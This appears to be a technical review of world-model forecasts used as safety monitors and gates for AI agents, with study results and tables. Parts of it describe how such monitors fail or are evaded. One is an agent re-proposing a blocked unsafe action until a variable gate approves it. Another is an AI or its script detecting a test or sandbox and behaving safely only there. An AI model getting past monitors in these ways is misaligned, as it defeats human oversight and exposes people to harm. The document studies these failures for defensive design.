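When a monitor blocks an action, nobody finds out what the action would have done. Suppose a monitor examines 1,000 actions and blocks 100, and 9 of the 900 it allows turn out to be harmful. The records would be the same whether 91 of the blocked actions were harmful or only 9. In the first case, the monitor caught 91% of the harmful actions, while in the second it caught half of them and also blocked 91 harmless ones.

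This also distorts later training and calibration. If engineers retrain the world model on actions that ran, the training data will include few of the actions that the previous version predicted would be dangerous. A false prediction of disaster can persist indefinitely because the monitor keeps blocking the action whose outcome would correct it.

One remedy is to let a random sample of blocked actions run. If 4 of 10 turn out to be harmful, the best estimate for all 100 blocked actions is 40, although a 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 74. This is acceptable for reversible actions, such as changing a display setting, but not for large payments or account deletions, where engineers most need to know whether the monitor is right. For those, they have to rely on human labels or on trials in a copy of the environment.

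### Turning latent forecasts into words

People can't read a latent forecast until it is translated, and the translation can be wrong even when the forecast is right. *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of both forecast and translation errors in FOREWARN, a system that chooses among a robot arm's possible plans.

The robot's control program proposes 100 plans, and FOREWARN groups them into six. A latent world model predicts 64 future vectors for each plan, and the system keeps 16 of them. An added layer converts these vectors into a form that Llama 3.2, a vision-language model, can take in place of an image. The researchers trained Llama on narrations they wrote themselves, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle". Llama narrates each of the six futures, then uses the narrations and the user's request to pick a plan.

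The table gives the share of narrations that a person judged correct when the robot picked up a cup or a bag of chips. The image versions used GPT-4o without further training.

| What the narrator received | Cup | Bag |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted latent vectors (FOREWARN) | 87% | 75% |
| Latent vectors encoded from the real outcome | 92% | 77% |
| Images decoded from the predicted vectors | 36% | 33% |
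| Images of the real outcome | 61% | 43% |
| The current image and planned movements, with no forecast | 37% | 36% |

Replacing FOREWARN's predicted vectors with vectors of the real outcome barely improved its narrations, so most of the errors came from translating the vectors into text. Nearly a quarter of the bag narrations were wrong even with the real outcome's vectors. Decoding the vectors into images for GPT-4o to describe worked much worse, but GPT-4o also struggled with real images, so the decoder was only part of the problem.

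Words had an advantage only when the task changed. With the original instructions, a classifier that scored the predicted vectors directly did as well as FOREWARN, succeeding in 80% of trials with the cup and 70% with the bag. The researchers then told the robot that the cup's handle was covered in oil, which made the usual grip unsafe. FOREWARN still succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 0% for the classifier. With a new instruction for the bag, FOREWARN succeeded in 70% of trials and the classifier in 10%. Wu and colleagues report 20 trials for each figure, but their error margins are consistent with 10, so only the large differences are reliable.

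FOREWARN chooses a plan based on the same sentences a user would read, so its choice is easier to audit than a verdict with a rationale attached. But it describes only the most likely future, so its description of a plan with a one-in-five chance of crushing the chips could leave out that risk. It also always picks one of the six plans, so a safety monitor built this way would need a rule for rejecting them all. The whole process takes 3.7 seconds, including 0.1 for the world model, so it can run before the robot reaches for a cup but is too slow once a bag has started to tip.

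### Forecasts that answer questions

A world model can also answer specific questions about the future instead of describing it. In *Semantic World Models*, Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to do this for simulated robots. From a camera image, a series of planned movements and a question such as "Did the red cube tip over?", the model gives a probability for each answer.

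To choose movements, the system defines a task as a set of questions $Q_i$ with desired answers $A_i^*$ and weights $W_i$. From the current image $S$, a series of movements $a$ has the value

$$V(S,a)=\sum_i W_i\,p(A_i^*\mid S,a,Q_i)$$

A monitor could use a single question, "Is a sweet outside the bag?", and block the movement if the probability of "yes" is too high. The answer works like a named variable defined by a sentence instead of a formula.

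If the model gave probability $p$ to the answer that turned out to be correct, its forecast receives a penalty of $-\ln p$, the same measure that Berg and colleagues used in training. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, so a confident error is penalized heavily.

On questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks, the best version answered 92.9% correctly for familiar combinations of blocks and 88.3% for new ones. This accuracy may be too low for a rule that needs several answers, because if errors were independent, five answers at 93% accuracy would all be right only about 70% of the time. The model also answers each question separately, so it could predict both that a cup will stay upright and that the cup will fall over. A monitor could query the model about the same danger in two ways and treat a contradiction as a warning.

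The researchers compared their question-answering model with one that generated a video of the future and then answered questions about it. When the robot stacked blocks against an unfamiliar background, it succeeded in 70% and 72% of trials with the question-answering model, and in 50% and 28% with the video model. But the two versions also searched for movements in different ways, so the form of the forecast may not explain the whole difference.

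The training answers came from the exact object positions in the simulator, which real robots don't have. Existing vision-language models could supply these answers from images instead, but only with 87% to 92% accuracy.

### Vectors with a physical meaning

Words and answers translate a vector after the network has learned it. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, argue for building physical meaning into the vector from the start. They call a world model physically interpretable if a function $v$ translates its latent vectors $z$ into physical variables, such as position and speed, and the translation stays correct as the model predicts forward:

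$$v(\text{dyn}(z))=\text{dyn}_{\text{phys}}(v(z))$$

Here $\text{dyn}$ is the learned transition model and $\text{dyn}_{\text{phys}}$ is the real physics. Suppose a vector translates to "6.2 metres from the wall, moving at 4 m/s". If the cart keeps its speed for half a second, it will be 4.2 metres from the wall, so the predicted vector must translate to 4.2 metres too. A model can fail this test even if its vector for the present state translates correctly.

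Some researchers have tried to verify camera-based controllers by proving that they behave safely on images from a generative model. Peper and colleagues object that such a proof guarantees nothing about the physical world if nobody can relate the model's latent vectors to physical states. They add that even an interpretable model would still differ from the physical world, and that measuring this difference is an open problem.

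They also recommend splitting the image generator into smaller networks that a program can verify one at a time. In their test, splitting it in three made the generator 28% smaller for a pole-balancing task and 78% smaller for a simulated moon landing, but raised the average image error by 81% and 63%, respectively.

Learning the translation normally requires recordings with exact physical measurements. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin's 2024 system needs only rough ones, such as a range from a noisy position sensor. The designer supplies the equations of motion, and the system learns unknown constants such as a pole's mass. In the two simulated tasks where the true constants were known, its estimates had small errors. The system also predicted physical states more accurately than ordinary sequence models over 30 steps. The method is much better suited to objects whose equations engineers know,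 such as cars and poles, than to objects like an open bag of sweets.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a symbolic model alongside the learned one and measure how far the two differ. A program could then analyze the symbolic model and account for that difference.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The most ambitious proposal for checking forecasts comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a highly capable AI system, because testers may miss dangerous inputs and conditions change after release. They want such systems to come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

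- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

They grade each part by the safety it would provide. The grades for world models run from no model at all, through "black-box" simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that human experts have audited or that follow provably from physics. Most of the image, latent and language forecasters covered so far would count as black boxes. SafePred's policies rank near the bottom of the scale for specifications because a language model interprets them. The water-tank shield ranks much higher because it has a model that an engineer can read, a rule in formal logic and a proof, but it controls only a valve.

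In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this scheme has only moved the safety problem "around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend that effort on studying the threats directly. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson also doubts that strong guarantees against major AI threats are achievable in the near term.

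Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ over $n$ steps. For $\epsilon = 0.1\%$ and 100 steps, that is about 90%. Using this bound requires establishing $\epsilon$, but a monitor that blocks the most dangerous actions collects no data on how accurately the model predicts their outcomes.

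They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be a serious danger, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This is a good reason to think such a model could exist, perhaps inside the AI system itself, but it doesn't show that people could read or verify the model.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, distinguishes accuracy from exactness in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model that puts the temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact temperature. The designer needs a sound over-approximation, like the coarse grid for the cart. In the comments on her post, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that useful bounds like this are feasible "risible", and another commenter asks how anyone would construct one for human psychology. If a monitor used a bound wide enough to cover everything a person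 might do after reading an email, it would probably block every email.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, defends a narrower use in the same discussion. The AI system would have to submit a proof with each proposed action, and a simple gatekeeper program would check the proof before allowing the action. For a machine that makes DNA, the rule could be a list of sequences that a biosafety board has approved. Nobody would need to model the human body, because the gatekeeper would only have to enforce the list. The board would still have to decide which sequences are safe.

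AI systems have become much better at writing computer-checked proofs since this exchange, which weakens the objection that such proofs take too much work. But it doesn't make the model used in a proof match the world any better. So the case for guarantees is strongest where software defines the relevant state, as with file permissions, and weakest where the outcome depends on how people react.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that monitoring a running system would be pointless if its designers really had a guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and comparing forecasts with outcomes is one way to discover that it isn't. Dalrymple and colleagues want the system to hand over to a trustworthy backup when such an error is found.

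### Trying the action in a copy

A monitor can run an action in a copy of the environment, often called a sandbox, and inspect the result instead of forecasting it. For the onboarding folder, it could copy the files and their permissions, create the link in the copy and list everyone who gains access. Sentinel's copied graph is a small sandbox, and the Atari emulator was a complete one.

Running an action in a faithful copy of the agent's environment removes most of the doubt about whether the forecast is correct. It can also show what a blocked action would have done, which would otherwise go unrecorded. The monitor still has to judge the result, and a person may still need a summary, since a list of 4,000 changed files can be as hard to read as a latent vector.

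Many actions affect systems that nobody can copy. Yu and colleagues note that phone agents work on live interfaces, where each tap can change something outside the phone. A copied phone can't show how a bank will respond to a payment unless it has a network connection, and then it may make the real payment. A test version of the bank's service would help if the bank offers one, but it may not apply the same limits or fraud checks as the real one.

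Copies also go out of date. If HR adds the pay guidance to the folder after the monitor has copied it, the trial will show no problem. A trial shows only what happens while it runs, so a script set to delete files on Friday may look harmless in a trial on Thursday.

A program can also behave differently in a copy. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI system might recognise a test and act safely only during it. A single tap can't recognise a test, but a script the agent has written could check the computer's name or network connection before doing anything harmful.

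For robots, the only copy of the environment available for trials is a simulator, which is itself a world model and can mispredict how sweets slide out of a bag. Even in software, trials take time, as Gu and colleagues found with the web agent that explored by clicking and backtracking. A monitor could reserve trials for actions that are hard to undo but easy to test in a copy, such as running a script that reorganises a shared drive.

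## Whether a forecast makes the agent act more safely

An accurate forecast prevents harm only if it changes what the agent does. In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested whether forecasts written in words do this. They varied how much control the forecast had over the agent, then replaced its content with nonsense to see whether the content mattered.

### The same forecast as advice and as a gate

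Suppose an agent is about to publish a report that still contains people's names. The study compared three settings:

- With no forecast, the agent publishes the report unless it notices the problem itself.
- With the forecast as advice, the agent can ask a world model what publishing would lead to. It decides whether to ask and whether to act on the answer.
- With the forecast as a gate, the world model checks the action before it runs. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and has to propose something else, which goes through the same check.

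The gate follows the design of SafePred, which improved both safety and task completion in tests by Chen and colleagues. The agents ran on four models: GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini-3.7-Flash, Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. In the main comparison, each agent's model also made its forecasts.

The digital tasks come from HarnessAudit, a set of 210 tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and office work. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scores safety by subtracting points from full marks whenever an agent uses a forbidden tool, opens a file outside its task or discloses something it shouldn't. The household tasks come from *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which has 161 simulated scenarios with 388 hazards. A run is a safe success only if the agent finishes the task and takes each precaution at the right time. For example, it must wipe a stained plate before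 putting an apple on it.

The table gives each score with no forecast, with advice and with the gate, in that order. Digital scores range from 0 to 100, and household scores are percentages of runs.

| Agent | Digital: safety | Digital: completion | Household: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
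| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

On the digital tasks, the gate improved safety for all four agents, though GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less work. On the household tasks, it helped only Gemini, and that gain is doubtful. Gemini's percentages are consistent with 32 safe successes in 157 scored runs without a forecast and 31 in only 94 with the gate. If the unscored runs were mostly difficult, the gate may have made no difference.

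Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra's safe successes on the household tasks were 5.5 percentage points lower in the advice setting, but it never consulted the world model there, so forecasts can't have caused the drop. On the digital tasks, Qwen scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 for safety in three sets of runs without forecasts. Gemini's 2.7-point gain with the gate is not much larger than that 2-point spread.

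Qwen's gain also depended on the forecaster. The gate added 8.3 points when Qwen made its own forecasts, but only 2.7 when Gemini made them and 3.7 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. Advice lowered Qwen's safety score with all three forecasters.

Running the agent with the gate used 6.3 times as many tokens as running it without a forecast on the digital tasks, and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks, because the world model has to read the history and the policies at every check and the agent has to think again after every blocked action.

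### Agents that don't ask, or ask for reassurance

The agents seldom consulted the world model, so its forecasts had little chance to help. They consulted it at least once in 25% to 47% of runs on the digital tasks and in at most 16% on the household tasks. After a consultation on a digital task, the agent usually changed its next action, but unsafe actions became safe only 0% to 20% of the time.

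Zhao and colleagues also trace individual runs. In one, an agent had prepared a compliance report and queried the world model about filing it. The model predicted that nothing would go wrong, because the report contained no social security numbers, birth dates or phone numbers. The agent filed it, and the benchmark recorded a violation of a different rule, about access to neighbouring cases. In two other runs, the agent also treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of its planned action. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

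Agents can also make poor use of accurate forecasts. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models tasks such as crossing a frozen lake in a grid game and moving objects with a robot arm. The world model was an exact copy of the environment. An agent could try an action in the copy and receive up to three pictures of the result.

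GPT-5 used the copy in 21% of runs, while Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all of them. Across the nine models, the average success rate was about 37% without the copy, 33% when it was optional and 22% when agents were told to use it before every action. Agents misread the pictures, repeatedly planned the same step, or used the copy only to check a guess they had already made.

The drop under compulsory use also has a simpler cause. Each trial in the copy used one of the agent's 15 turns. GPT-4o-mini averaged 14 turns and spent about 12 of them on trials, which left about two for real actions. A monitor that runs its forecasts outside the agent's turn limit would avoid this problem. Qian and colleagues measured task success rather than safety.

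Advice seems to work better when the agent doesn't have to ask for it. ProbGuard automatically adds its warnings to the agent's prompt, stating the rule at stake, the current situation and the probability behind the prediction. In the household tests by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, unsafe outcomes fell to 14.1% with these warnings, compared with 29.2% when ProbGuard halted the agent instead, at a lenient threshold that allowed about the same completion rate. *ToolSafe* (2026) also reports better safety and more completed work when a guard's feedback goes back to the agent, whereas ending the task at the first sign of an attack reduced the harmless work completed.

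### Accurate on average, but blind to risk

The forecasts may also have been poor. To test them separately, Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the beginnings of recorded runs and asked them whether a particular action would break a rule. This was either the agent's next action or a later one, up to five steps ahead in the digital tasks and two in the household tasks.

Many of the models had high accuracy but missed a large share of the risky actions, which can happen because most actions are harmless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky, and a model flags 10 of those 50 and nothing else. It is right 96% of the time but misses 80% of the risky actions. For several models, the share of risks caught fell sharply after the first step while accuracy stayed about the same. For Qwen3.5-27B at the longest horizon, with the full rules available, forecasting step by step was more accurate than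 predicting the distant risk directly but caught fewer risks, so a developer who chose between the two methods by accuracy would pick the worse one for safety.

The decline had exceptions. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, caught a fairly steady share of risks when it predicted them directly, and some household results improved again at later steps.

The scoring is also strict about timing. If a model predicts a leak but places it one step too late, this counts as one miss and one false alarm, even though the forecast would have given a monitor a useful warning. And because the model receives only the next action, it also has to predict what the agent will do afterwards. Some of the errors at long horizons therefore come from the agent's unpredictability rather than from poor modelling of the environment.

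### Replacing the forecast with nonsense

In the last part of the study, the researchers kept the gate but altered the world model's text. They deleted the explanation, damaged its key words, or replaced it with filler or with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. In all four cases, the gate kept the original judgement of whether the action was risky. A fifth version, full inversion, also reversed the judgement, so the gate blocked actions the model considered safe and allowed those it considered dangerous.

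They also replaced the forecast with the result of running the action in a sandbox. The table gives safety and completion on the digital tasks.

| Forecast behind the gate | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Irrelevant text, original judgement | 88.6 / 71.9 | Safer than normal, less completed | Less safe than normal, less completed |
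| Full inversion | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

When given irrelevant text instead of normal forecasts, Qwen scored 3.5 points higher on safety, but its completion score fell by more than 10 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains don't require a meaningful explanation. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't make the forecast useless, because the gate still received the real judgement. The explanation seems to have mainly helped Qwen find an acceptable way to finish the task. For Gemini, it also helped with safety.

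The inverted forecasts produced the highest safety scores, but the agent did almost nothing in those runs. The world model probably predicted that most actions would be safe, so inverting its forecasts made the gate block most of them. Because Liu and colleagues subtract points only for violations, an agent that never acts gets a perfect safety score. They also found that violations rise with the number of actions an agent takes, so anything that slows the agent down tends to improve its score.

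The sandbox results were no better than ordinary forecasts for Qwen and GLM, but they raised Gemini's safety score by 10 points without reducing completion, so better information can help at least some agents. The reason violations remained is less clear. The sandbox covers only the action under review and the rules available to it, so the remaining violations may come from actions the gate didn't check or from rules missing from its list. The researchers' explanation is that later decisions can undo what an earlier check established, and both explanations could be true.

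### Telling protection from obstruction

A gate's safety score means little without a completion score. Liu and colleagues' overall measure includes both, multiplying safety by a weighted average of completion (weight 0.7), the quality of individual actions and stability under disruption. A simpler measure, safety times completion, gives Qwen 0.64 with no forecast, 0.70 with the normal gate, 0.64 with irrelevant text and 0.12 with inverted forecasts. By this simpler measure, the normal gate slightly improved the scores of all four agents on the digital tasks, a more favourable result than the study's title suggests.

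Other benchmarks penalise obstruction in different ways. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan let a blocked agent revise its proposal a limited number of times, and count the task as a failure if the guard approves none of the proposals. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports refusals and completed tasks as well as successful attacks, and finds that guards that stopped most attacks often did so by preventing the agent from finishing legitimate work.

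The second safeguard is to test the gate with corrupted forecasts as a control. If the gate scores just as well when its forecasts are wrong, the forecasts are not what makes it safe. Fully inverting the forecasts changes how many actions the gate blocks as well as which ones, so a gate that blocked the same share of actions at random would be a more informative control. For Qwen, the normal gate cut the points lost to violations by about a third, from 23.2 to 14.9. If a random gate cut them by nearly as much, most of the benefit would come from slowing the agent down.

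A good gate can still lower task completion, because some tasks have no safe solution. Caution in general can also lower it. When Lu and colleagues told household agents to think through the hazards before planning, without using a forecasting model or gate, safety improved by an average of 9.3% while task success fell by 9.4%.

### When the agent can try again

A gate like SafePred's leaves the agent some influence over the result, because the agent can propose another action after each refusal. This went wrong in one of the household runs, where an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow that. The agent proposed pouring again, and this time the world model gave the action a risk of 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, on the grounds that careful pouring would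 make the hazard manageable. The strip was still live, and the run failed both its safety check and its task check.

An agent can get an unsafe action past a gate whose judgement varies by proposing it repeatedly. If the gate catches 80% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of three unsafe proposals gets through is $1-0.8^3$, or about 49%. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A developer could reduce the problem by keeping a refused action blocked until the fact that led to the refusal changes, which here is the state of the power strip.

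Shields and safety filters use a fixed rule to compute the verdict from the state and the action, so the same state and action always produce the same verdict. The agent can't ignore the forecast, and no second model has to interpret it.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that such a filter doesn't have to reduce performance. Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the actions that are certain to keep the system out of the unsafe set. A perfect filter $\phi$ satisfies two conditions:

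$$\phi(s,a)\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{for every } a,\qquad \phi(s,a)=a\ \text{whenever } a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

The first condition means that the filter lets only safe actions run, however badly the agent chooses. The second means that the filter never changes a safe action, so the agent can still carry out the best safe strategy. An agent that learns the best strategy available behind the filter therefore does as well as one that took safety into account from the beginning. In simulated robot tasks, filtered agents had no violations during training and ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered ones.

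The theorem assumes a perfect filter and an agent that trains with that filter in place. Without such training, an agent may keep proposing the same unsafe action, and the machine may jerk back and forth as the filter overrides it each time. Most language-model agents are monitored only after training, so an office assistant could also keep proposing the same unsafe action. Office actions are also harder to replace than motor commands, because the closest safe email is harder to define than the closest safe speed.

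Corrupting the forecast would affect a shield very differently. In the earlier example of the cart rolling towards a wall, a correct forecast makes the filter brake in time, but a forecast with the sign reversed makes it let the cart hit the wall. An inverted gate makes an office agent look safe because the agent breaks no rules by doing nothing, but the cart is already moving and stays safe only if the filter brakes at the right time.

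### Levels the study did not test

Zhao and colleagues tested only forecasts in words, but their warning about obstruction applies at every level of abstraction because it concerns blocking, whatever form the forecast takes. ProbGuard, which uses named variables, showed the same pattern. At its strictest setting, the household agent was very safe but completed only a tenth of its tasks.

The findings about how agents use explanations apply less directly to a latent monitor such as DreamGuard, which gives the agent no description of the predicted outcome to misread or take as reassurance. DreamGuard resembles the version of the gate with the explanation deleted, which reduced completion for GLM and Gemini. But in the test by Lin and colleagues, DreamGuard hardly reduced the number of harmless tasks the agent completed. The agents and tasks were different, so this doesn't settle how much an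 explanation helps.

Developers could run the corrupted-forecast control on a latent monitor by giving its risk classifier the vector predicted for a different action. This swap would not change the monitor's design. Lin and colleagues tested a version without a forecast, which raised more false alarms, but removing the forecast also changed the design.

This control is less necessary when a structured forecast is checked against a written rule. If the rule blocks any link open to "anyone", a program can verify that changing the link's access field changes the verdict. The agent may still find a route the rule doesn't cover, such as emailing the file as an attachment.

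The closest evidence on images is the test by Qian and colleagues, in which accurate images gave little help to agents that were free to interpret them. That test covered only images given as advice. A gate based on images would need its own test, for example one in which the judge sometimes receives the predicted screen for a different tap.
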